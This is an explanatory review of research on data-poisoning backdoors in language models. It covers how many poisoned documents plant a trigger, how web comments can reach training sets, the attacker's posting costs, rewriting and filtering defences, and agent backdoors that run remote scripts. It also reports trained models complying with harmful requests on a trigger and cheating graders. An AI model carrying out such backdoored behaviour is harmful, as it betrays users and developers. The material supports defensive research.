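Other researchers have used a graph earlier, to supply facts before the model answers. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* (2026) compared 78 pairs of answers. Eleven answers from the model alone contained at least one unsupported statement, while none from the model with the graph did. Neither model had been deliberately poisoned, so the result supports the general idea of using a graph but not the check itself.

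### Tests on newer models

The follow-up studies mostly used far higher doses than Alber and colleagues did, or poisoned a different stage of training. Churina and colleagues further trained small versions of Qwen, a family of open Chinese models, on true and false statements about 52 subjects. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false claims about capital cities, and a small one on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires.

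| Study | False text in the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues | 0.001% of tokens | 4.8% increase in harmful content |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfires | 1.76% of tokens | False claim in 15 of 36 answers, against 1 of 36 after neutral text |
| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals (two smallest models) | About 35% of tokens | False capital preferred on every direct question |
| Churina and colleagues | 10% of statements | False answer preferred in 5–9% of cases |
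| Churina and colleagues | 90% or more of statements | False answer preferred in over 55% of cases |

The 10% result is less reassuring than it looks beside the *Nature Medicine* one, because the percentages have different bases. The extra training in *Layer of Truth* contained only statements about the chosen subjects, so at 10% there were nine true statements for every false one. True text about vaccines in the Pile presumably outnumbered the 2,000 generated articles too. The results may differ because of what was measured, since a model can write something harmful about vaccines without changing its answer to any particular question. None of these experiments repeats the original at the same dose, so the 0.001% result still rests largely on one team's work.

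The bushfire test shows that a model can repeat a false story without repeating its details. The posts claimed more than 180 arrests for arson, but police had reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires. Of the 15 answers that repeated the arson claim, only seven gave the number 183, so a developer searching for that number would have missed the other eight.

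Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether a direct question reveals the damage. In their game, a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. All eight models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time when asked directly, yet false picks in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The opposite also happened. At half the dose, the smallest model's pick switched from the true capital to the false one in 63 games, and 26 of those involved facts it still got right when asked directly. A developer who gets good answers from a model to a few questions about vaccines has therefore not ruled out poisoning.

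Hospitals may face greater risks from sources other than the public web. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) focuses on insiders who already handle medical data, though its attack scenarios are hypothetical. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026), hostile text that a system reads while in use is often a more pressing concern than poisoned training data. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* (2026) describes a test of nine models in which several accepted a fake discharge note recommending cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus.

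A developer who finds poison in a model might try training it further on true statements. Tian and Rizoiu did this with a small model that had learned false capitals in place of true ones, and it again preferred the right capital at least 96.4% of the time. But in games that required it to pick a city, it chose correctly only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from guessing, while a clean model given the same extra training scored 88.4%. A model that had first been trained on both the false and the true statements chose correctly 82.7% of the time after the extra training. This mixed training is closer to what an outsider could cause, because someone who publishes on the web can add false articles to a training set but cannot remove the true ones.

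## A backdoor from 250 documents

When Alber and colleagues extended their estimate to LLaMA 2, they kept the poison's share of the training data constant. Most researchers at the time also thought of poison as a share of the data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* assumes an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training set, which is a billion tokens for every trillion the developer collects. If an attacker needs a fixed share, the biggest models look the safest, because they usually train on the most data.

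That team trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters and tried four attacks. In three, a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour a product or a false fact. After post-training, all but the harmful-request attack still had a measurable effect. The gibberish attack was the strongest. It produced gibberish in up to 100% of answers to prompts with the trigger, and it still clearly worked when the team cut the poisoned share of the training data to 0.001%.

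*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning* argues that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data with timed Wikipedia edits, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data its models trained on. Wikipedia's share of newer training sets is too small for that. Every model in the experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens, and the results could not show whether poisoning a larger training set takes more.

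### Seventy-two models

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues set out to separate the two measures. They came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, from Anthropic, and from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of computing power, so the training sets ran from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set.

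In that series the model and its training set grow together, so the poison might still work in a larger training set only because the larger model learns faster. The team therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of data. This gave eight combinations of model and data, each tested with three amounts of poisoned data. They trained every version three times to allow for chance, for a total of 72 models.

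The planted behaviour was the gibberish attack from the earlier paper. Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The researchers chose this attack partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant. Their measure was perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens. If the *N* tokens of a text have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

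perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

A perplexity of 100 means that a typical token had a probability of 1%. The team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because an increase that large made the text noticeably worse.

The attack failed in every model with 100 poisoned documents and worked in every model with 250. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data, about 600 times less than the 0.1% that earlier work had assumed. According to Anthropic's charts, perplexity at the end of training had risen by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the other three, so the smallest model was the least affected even though poison made up the largest share of its data.

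The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents each time. In the two largest models, it began to show after roughly 100 to 125 and was close to full strength by 200 to 300. In the 600-million-parameter model, it appeared later, after about 150 to 250, whether the model was trained on half the normal amount of clean text, the normal amount or double. This last comparison is the clearest evidence in the paper because only the amount of clean text changed.

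The team tested no dose between 100 and 250 documents, so the minimum may be lower than 250. The older results fit the same range when the poison is measured in tokens rather than as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning*, the attack clearly worked at 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or one million tokens, but not at the next dose down, 100,000. Souly and colleagues' attack failed at about 168,000 tokens and succeeded at 420,000. The match is only rough, since the earlier team wrote its poison as short chats and measured the effect after post-training.

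### Switching languages and obeying harmful requests

Gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, so the researchers tried a second backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training from a halfway copy of the 6.9-billion-parameter model in Pythia, a family of open models whose makers published copies saved at many points during training. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, but models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often.

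In a related test, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia from three points, the last almost at the end of its original training. Each copy learned the German backdoor well from four batches made up entirely of poison, however much clean text it had already seen. (A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters.) Four of Pythia's batches hold about 4,100 examples, far more than 250. The researchers found that poison works less efficiently when it is packed densely into a batch, and they suspect the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. An outside attacker's documents would probably be spread thinly, which is more efficient.

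The researchers then poisoned fine-tuning data. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They repeated the test on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public fine-tuning service. The German backdoor's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

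For those GPT-3.5 results, they fitted a formula that gives the attack success rate from the total number of examples, *n*, and the number of poisoned ones, *k*:

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*)

With no poison, the exponent is 1 and success is close to zero. Each added poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.9, which pushes the success rate towards 100%. Solving for *k* shows that the poison needed for a given success rate grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. Increasing *n* from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the poison needed for 80% success by about 17%. The 0.9 is heavily rounded, but it cancels out of this comparison. The corresponding formula for Pythia's pretraining does not contain *n*. Souly and colleagues warn that a computer search picked these formulas and that slightly different data could have produced others, so they are a poor guide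 to much larger training sets.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depended on training settings that an outsider neither knows nor controls. One is the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the model's parameters. Raising it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5 cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

### Why the count may matter more than the share

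A likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. Training on a recipe or a news report does little to change what the model writes after a string that appears in neither. The poisoned documents all train the same response to the trigger, so adding clean text lowers their share of the data but does little to weaken their effect. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would offset some dilution. Their experiments show the pattern but do not establish its cause.

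If this explanation is right, the result may not extend to attacks without a trigger. The false vaccine articles that Alber and colleagues generated competed with true articles about vaccines, and a larger training set contains more of those. The share of text on a subject that is false could then matter a great deal, and the number of articles an attacker needs for LLaMA 2 might be closer to their estimate of 40,000 than to a few hundred. Neither team tested a fixed number of such articles in training sets of different sizes.

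Work on models that match images with text also supports the idea that the number of poisoned samples matters. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) kept the poison rate fixed while enlarging the dataset. The attack's success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned samples and then flattened out, whereas it should have stayed level if only the poison rate mattered. *ToxicTextCLIP* credits the idea to a 2022 study by Carlini and Terzis, so researchers had suspected it for image models well before the experiments on language models.

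By contrast, *Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of models built for studying memorization, describes a "dilution" effect. Models memorized the same test passages less strongly when the passages were inserted into a training set of 500 billion tokens rather than 100 billion. The two findings may be compatible, because remembering the exact wording of one passage is a different task from learning a crude rule that hundreds of documents repeat. Still, the *Hubble* result is a reason not to assume that dilution never protects a model.

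### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that adding clean data strengthened the poison in some cases. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. Another fresh copy, fine-tuned on the same 5,000 lists mixed with 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users, answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

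Longer training does not explain the result. The team trained another copy on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps, and it still answered in English. In a separate experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on simple tasks, each introduced by an instruction to care only about passing the grader. The training set always had 970 examples. When all of them were poisoned, 6.7% of answers with that instruction were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests. When only a fifth were poisoned and the rest were honest answers without the instruction, the figure rose to 15.7%.

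Clarke and colleagues explain this by contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German, and it mostly links German to the task. Clean lists show the same task without the name or the German source, which leaves the name as the better clue. The team expresses this in a simple statistical model, where *L* is the fraction of the planted behaviour that the trained model should show:

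*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qC*))

*P* is the number of poisoned examples, *C* is the number of clean ones, and *a* and *c* are constants. *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give *L* = 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 76%. But no amount of clean data can raise *L* above 1/(1 + *c*/*P*), which for 250 poisoned examples would be 14%. So clean data can make the poisoning more effective, but the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In the experiments with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to learn the behaviour from about 500 poisoned ones.

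Neither the count nor the rate is therefore enough to predict what happens, because the kind of clean data also matters. When the team replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared completely. A developer who trains a test model on a suspicious batch of data alone could therefore miss a backdoor that emerges only in the full mixture.

It is doubtful whether the effect occurs in pretraining, which Clarke and colleagues did not test. They found that adding more clean data weakened the poison again once batches averaged less than one poisoned example. Souly and colleagues' largest run had only about one poisoned document per billion tokens, so nearly all batches contained none. Yet the gibberish backdoor worked as well there as in smaller runs. The model can learn that backdoor without a contrast because it is visible in every poisoned document.

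### Why 250 is not a general threshold

Later studies of AI agents also found that the number of poisoned examples matters, but their numbers differ. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found across 161 fine-tuning runs that this number determined whether a backdoor took hold. Fewer than 750 poisoned examples never worked, even when they made up nearly half of the data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a harder behaviour in pretraining, and 250 documents had no effect after post-training at any of its three model sizes.

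| Study | Planted behaviour | Stage poisoned | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | 100 failed, 250 worked |
| Souly and colleagues | German answers (GPT-3.5) | Fine-tuning | 50–90 for 80% success |
| Clarke and colleagues | German answers learned from number lists (Qwen3-8B) | Fine-tuning | About 500, with 100,000 clean examples |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Hidden action by an agent | Fine-tuning | None below 750, common from about 1,000 |
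| *Agentic Backdoors* | Harmful command by an agent | Pretraining | 250 failed at every size |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the studies used different models and definitions of success, and only the last one measured a pretraining backdoor after full post-training. Even so, the results vary too widely to treat 250 as the number of documents a backdoor needs in general. A safer reading is that each behaviour has its own threshold, and that for some simple triggered behaviours the threshold rises slowly or not at all as clean data is added.

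### Fading under further training

A real model goes through much more training after being trained on the poisoned data. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text alone, the German backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though the attack had worked almost perfectly in every case beforehand. They had only three such cases and drew no general rule from them. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

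They also tried a stand-in for safety training, in which the model learned from German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew what they had planted and trained directly against it, which a developer can't deliberately do with an unknown backdoor. If the backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, though, ordinary safety training already works against it, which may be why that attack failed in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning*.

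The 250-document models never went through realistic post-training, and Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. The best evidence that a gibberish backdoor can survive post-training comes from the earlier paper, where it persisted through training on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. Almost nothing in such training would discourage gibberish after a rare string, because the string never comes up. The later agent experiments, which put poisoned models through several further stages of training, give a better idea of what happens to more dangerous behaviours.

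### Access to the training data

In its post about the study, Anthropic wrote that creating 250 documents is trivial compared with creating millions, which makes the weakness "far more accessible to potential attackers". It also wrote that an attacker's main problem is getting pages into the training data, and that anyone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

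The two statements apply to different attackers. Someone whose documents are sure to enter the training data gains little from needing fewer of them, since text costs almost nothing to produce. The lower count matters more to someone whose attempts mostly fail, because each document that gets in takes many attempts. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, placing 250 documents would take 250,000 attempts, about 600 times fewer than the 155 million needed to reach 0.1% of the 13-billion-parameter model's data. The finding does not improve the odds of any single attempt. Graf and colleagues estimate that even with the lower count, someone working through website comments would have to post on 100,000 to a million pages.

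The longer page would also need to be about as long as three or four novels to hold 420,000 tokens. Olmo 3's first filters removed pages that were too long, and other developers may do the same. Souly and colleagues' finding about densely packed poison suggests that one enormous page might also teach a model less than the same text spread over hundreds of pages. Anthropic uses the longer page in an argument but did not test it. An attacker who controlled a whole site that the crawler visits could spread the text over many pages of normal length, so the broader point about access still holds.

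On the real web, filters would probably have caught these documents, because filters for bad writing are good at detecting long runs of random tokens. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning* makes the same point about its own gibberish attack, but notes that some sources are filtered more lightly. An attacker can write more natural poison for a subtler behaviour, but Anthropic points out that earlier work found such behaviours, including insecure code and bypassed safety training, harder to plant.

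Nobody tested the result at the size of today's leading models either. The study's Oxford group announced in October 2025 that 250 documents can create a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". That is true of the models they trained, the largest of which was trained on 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 23 times larger. The trend was flat across a fortyfold range of training-set sizes, so it is reasonable to worry about the next step up, but dilution or forgetting could still matter more over a much longer run. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns against joining separate laboratory results into a single attack that nobody has observed. The 250-document result is strong evidence for only one step of an attack, the effect on the model, and only for a behaviour that does little damage.

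Souly and colleagues published partly because they think defenders have the advantage. An attacker has to choose the poison first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. But *Agentic Backdoors* argues that such small doses require filters to catch nearly everything. A less perfect filter would still help against the gibberish backdoor. If it removed 90% of the poisoned documents, 25 of the 250 would remain, well below the 100 that failed. The attacker would have to get 2,500 documents to the filter for 250 to reach the training data.

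## Comments posted on ordinary websites

Souly and colleagues put their 250 documents directly into the training data. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI estimated how often text posted by an outsider on the open web would end up in training data. They studied comment sections, which appear on all kinds of ordinary sites.

The attacker in this study has the same access as an ordinary visitor, but can use software to post comments automatically and can run the filtering programs that some developers publish. The researchers took the idea from propaganda campaigns on social media, in which one operator runs many accounts to reach as many people as possible, though this attacker wants to reach crawlers.

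### The HALFLIFE estimate

Graf and colleagues call their method of estimating the inclusion probability HALFLIFE. Its formula is:

inclusion probability = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The three terms are the chances that a page accepts the comment, that the crawl and extraction keep it, and that the page passes the filters. Each applies only to pages that passed the previous step.

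The team searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of those pages, they replaced the existing comments with short question-and-answer texts. They then processed the pages with the extraction program and filters that Olmo 3's developers had used. The planted comment survived extraction on 71.9% of the pages, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters:

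0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead, but the measured steps multiply to 0.13%. The table follows a million crawled pages through each step.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,000,000 |
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,040 |
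| The page is in English | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| The page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | 1,340 |

Most of the losses after extraction have little to do with the poison. A comment under a well-written article is usually kept or discarded along with the article. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed the filters, compared with 5.5% of poisoned pages, and the difference was not significant. They also had an AI model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. Removing duplicates made no difference either, because the program compared whole pages and every page was different.

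Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found that other filters also let through poisoned and clean text at similar rates. They ran the data from three published poisoning attacks, along with clean versions of the same texts, through several sets of filters. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

### How many comments an attacker would post

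Suppose an attacker wants 250 poisoned pages in the training set, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, they would have to try about 186,000 pages chosen at random from the crawl. Most attempts would cost almost nothing, since 96.6% of the pages have no comments and the posting software would skip them.

A comment that is already on a page has about a 4% chance (71.9% × 5.5%) of reaching the training set, so the attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments to get 250 into it. An attacker who posted only on English pages would avoid most of the losses at the language filter and might need only about 2,600 comments, if English pages pass the remaining steps at the same rate as other pages.

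Graf and colleagues don't estimate what the attack would cost. Posting 6,300 comments at a rate of one every two minutes would take one person about 210 hours, or a little over five weeks of full-time work, and software would be much faster. On these figures, a small group could carry out the attack.

The researchers also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. This comparison describes how much of the web is exposed. No single attacker could affect all of it, because they would have to comment on every page that has comments, which is about 71 million in a crawl the size of Common Crawl's in June 2026.

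### Moderators and revisits

Not every page that shows comments accepts new ones. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues separately count 372,883 pages with commenting software, of which 84,429 (23%) accept posts from people without an account. If that share holds for the main sample, an attacker who avoids creating accounts would have to try about 820,000 random pages to find enough that accept such posts.

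Moderation could matter even more. The simulation replaced comments that site owners had already published, so the planted comments never had to get past a moderator or spam filter. WordPress, a popular program for running websites, appears on 85.2% of the pages with comments. WordPress' *Settings Discussion Screen* describes an option that holds every comment until an administrator approves it. New sites on Edublogs, a WordPress-based service for school blogs, by default hold comments from anyone without a previously approved comment, according to its *Controlling Comments Using Discussion Settings*.

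The team confirmed that automated posting works, but only on WordPress sites they had set up themselves. They didn't post on real sites because doing so could have harmed the sites or their users. As a result, nobody knows what share of such comments real moderators would let through. If moderators rejected nine out of ten, the attacker would have to post 63,000 comments instead of 6,300, and many site owners would be deleting similar messages at the same time.

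To enter Common Crawl's archive, a comment must also be online when the crawler visits the page. All the sampled pages were already in the archive, but the crawler rarely revisits old pages.

### Short comments and long documents

The figure of 6,300 comments combines results about two different kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues measured how often readable comments pass the filters. Their simulated comments contained questions and answers and averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. The threshold of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, whose documents averaged 1,680 tokens and consisted largely of gibberish that the same filters might well reject.

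The difference in length matters just as much. At 50 tokens each, 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, or 3% of the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. To match that total, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the training set, which would mean posting about 212,000.

It is unclear which number is more accurate. 250 short comments might be enough if learning a backdoor depends on how many separate times the model sees the trigger, but far too few if it depends on the total amount of poisoned text. Nobody has tested a backdoor made of comment-length documents, so 6,300 comments is best treated as an optimistic figure for the attacker. Longer comments would narrow the gap, but moderators would be more likely to notice them.

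### Other developers' filters

HALFLIFE measures one developer's pipeline, and different pipelines keep very different pages. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) compared three programs for extracting text, applying the same filters after each. Of the pages kept in at least one version, 61% were kept in only one. Comments that survive in Olmo 3's training data might therefore be missing from another developer's, and vice versa.

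Zhang and colleagues ran one collection of fluent but often false text through copies of the pipelines for three open training sets. The C4 pipeline kept 50.8% of the text, the FineWeb pipeline kept 13.0%, and the DCLM pipeline kept 0.1%. Because pipelines differ this much, the 0.13% figure for comments could be several times too high or too low for a given model. Outsiders can't work out the figure for the largest AI companies' models.

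Some evidence suggests that this kind of simulation predicts what really happens. Zhang and colleagues looked for machine-generated pages that a website had built to trap crawlers. Their copy of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of such pages from Common Crawl's archive. At that rate, about one of the 36 such pages in the two crawls they checked should have reached the published FineWeb dataset, and they found exactly one. A single page is weak evidence, but the comment study did not check its results against a real training set.

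### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues ran the same analysis on ads placed through advertising networks and found that their text almost never reaches a crawler's copy of the page, even though advertising looks like an easier way to put text on other people's sites. An advertiser can pay a network to show an ad on thousands of sites without asking each owner.

The researchers examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl. In the saved pages, 92.9% of the slots held only an empty placeholder. Common Crawl saves a page before any scripts run, and the ad loads only after a script in the visitor's browser runs an auction for the slot. Nearly all the other slots contained code that the researchers could not classify, 0.15% contained image banners, and none contained a text ad.

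Some other crawlers do run scripts, so the team loaded 10,000 of the pages again in an automated browser. Most of the ad slots now filled, but 75.9% of the ads loaded inside a frame that the browser isolates from the rest of the page, which keeps their words out of the page's text. Another 5.6% placed text in the page. The team checked these by hand and found no text from an advertiser, only Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray bits of code.

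An attacker could therefore spend a lot of money on ads and get nothing into the training data. The study left out sponsored articles and other advertising that a site's owner approves. Those might well reach a crawler, but buying them one at a time would be slow, and each owner would see the text before publishing it.

### What the comments did to models

Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to test whether such text changes a model. Their goal, borrowed from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, was to make a model favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. The attack used no trigger. For each of three pairs of companies, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the chosen company, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing.

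The test compared two versions of each answer, identical except that the companies' names were swapped. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's version. Unpoisoned models scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how much poisoning changed this score, in percentage points, when the poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

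| Model size | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.1% poison, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the highest dose, poisoning shifted the largest model by 19.0 points, but only 2.6 points remained after the team fine-tuned it on ordinary chat and safety examples. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. With 20 test questions per pair of companies, a change of two or three points could easily be chance. After fine-tuning, the largest model's shift was also about the same at all three doses, although the highest dose was a hundred times the lowest.

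This makes it doubtful that comments could noticeably bias a large assistant toward a brand, since developers train much bigger models than these and put them through much more post-training. But *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning*, which tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, found that similar poison still had a measurable effect after post-training, so it is too early to conclude that the bias always disappears in larger models.

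The format of the comments also mattered. The results in the table come from poison laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily find and remove. Poison with no labels marking the question and the answer is the hardest for a filter to spot. It shifted the largest model almost as much at first, by 18.2 points, but the shift disappeared after fine-tuning. When the poison was labeled simply as question and answer, a shift of 2.2 points remained after fine-tuning.

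The doses were also far larger than 250 comments. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on roughly 52 billion tokens, so a 0.1% dose is 52 million tokens, or about a million comments of average length. If 4% of comments survived, an attacker would have to post about 26 million comments. The researchers mixed the poison directly into the training data and repeated the same 40 texts many times, so this part of the study does not depend on how many comments a real attacker could place.

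These results also bear on the open question of whether the effect of poison without a trigger depends on the amount of poison or its share of the training data. A 0.01% dose, about 260,000 tokens, shifted the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points. A 0.001% dose, about 284,000 tokens, shifted the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points. Nearly the same amount of poison had nearly the same effect, although the larger model saw eleven times as much clean text. Another comparison fits less well, since about 600,000 tokens shifted the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while about 520,000 shifted the largest model by only 11.2. Graf and colleagues did not design the experiment to answer this question, and model size changed along with the amount of clean text. Still, the results suggest that a larger training set may dilute a slanted claim less than one would expect.

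### Rewriting the web before training

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison. They planted four kinds in pages that had passed all the filters, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rephrase each page, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | Share that survived rewriting |
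|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repeating earlier instructions after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Answering harmful requests after a trigger | 6.7% for the trigger, 70.0% for the harmful answer |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting nearly always destroyed the triggers, because a model asked for good English drops a meaningless string of characters. The other triggers the team tried survived no more often. Ordinary claims usually survived, because they read like something a writer would want to keep. Training only on rewritten text would therefore protect a developer fairly well against the gibberish backdoor, but not against propaganda. Keeping the original pages in the training set alongside the rewritten ones removes that protection.

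### Open-data models and smaller languages

Graf and colleagues expect some developers to be easier targets than others. The makers of open-data models, such as Olmo 3, publish their sources and filtering programs, so an attacker can study exactly what gets into the training data. It is not yet clear how much this helps. Revising the text of the comments did not make them more likely to get in, but knowing which sites supplied pages in the past might help an attacker choose where to post.

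Openness also helps defenders, since HALFLIFE would have been impossible without published filters. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models whose developers planted harmless backdoors in the training data, and presents the models as a testbed on which other researchers can practise finding poison.

Languages with little text on the web are another concern, because a small amount of poison can make up a large share of a model's training data in those languages. *FineWeb2* (2025) introduced a dataset with 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages, an average of fewer than 5 million per language. The smallest languages have far fewer.

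A few publishers can supply a large share of the pages in a language with little web text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted pages from state-owned or state-influenced news outlets in FineWeb and FineWeb2. These outlets supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, but only 1.0% of the Russian and 0.2% of the Chinese. Russia and China publish huge amounts of state media, but its share is small because their main languages have so much other text.

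Such dominance may already affect what models write. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared languages and found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. They describe this comparison as correlational, so it does not by itself prove that state media caused the difference. A state that runs newspapers for decades can also publish far more than two people with a laptop, though a small group would have much less text to compete with in a small language.

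How much an attacker gains by targeting a small language depends on the goal. If a backdoor needs a few hundred documents regardless of how much clean text surrounds them, it would be no easier to plant in Uyghur than in English. A false claim about a local politician might be much easier to plant, because a model may see only a few other pages on the subject. Small languages also have fewer comment sections to post in. Graf and colleagues tested only an English pipeline, so the inclusion probability for comments in other languages is unknown.

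### Defences that target comments

The three probabilities multiply, so a developer or site owner can stop the attack by bringing any one of them close to zero. Graf and colleagues propose several ways to do this but did not test any of them.

The most direct defence is for the extraction program to treat comments separately from the rest of the page, either by removing them all or by filtering them more strictly than the article above. Resiliparse, the program the team used, already has a setting that determines whether comment sections count as part of a page's main content, so some developers may only have to change one option. However, a model would also lose useful discussions, such as corrections that readers post under an article, and a program might fail to recognise comments on sites with unusual layouts.

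A developer could instead judge text by its source and give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account. Some developers already filter by source for other reasons. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), about a model for smaller European languages, describes blocking sites linked to Russian state propaganda, whatever the language, and removing Russian text on certain topics. A blocklist does little against comments, though, because the attacker posts on reputable sites.

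A program could also compare crawls and flag for review any paragraph that has appeared under an old article since the last crawl. Honest readers add comments between crawls too, so the check would work best for finding the same message appearing on many sites at once. It can't help with pages that no earlier crawl had collected, which made up more than a fifth of Common Crawl's June 2026 archive.

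Site owners can require an account, limit how fast anyone can post, or use moderation software that detects repetitive messages. They already have a reason to do so, since spam annoys their readers. WordPress runs most of the pages with comments, so making its default settings stricter could close a large share of them to anonymous posting.

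## Hidden commands planted in a command-line agent

The attacks in the earlier studies changed what a model writes or how it classifies pictures. An agent can also run commands on its user's computer, so a backdoor in an agent could steal files or install malicious software. In October 2026, researchers from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and several universities reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that they had planted such a backdoor through pretraining text alone, and that it remained after clean post-training.

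The agent in this study turns a request in plain language into a command for the computer's terminal. When the backdoor works, the agent writes a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it, which security researchers call remote code execution. The attacker can rewrite that script even after the model is in use, so they don't have to decide in advance what the attack will do.

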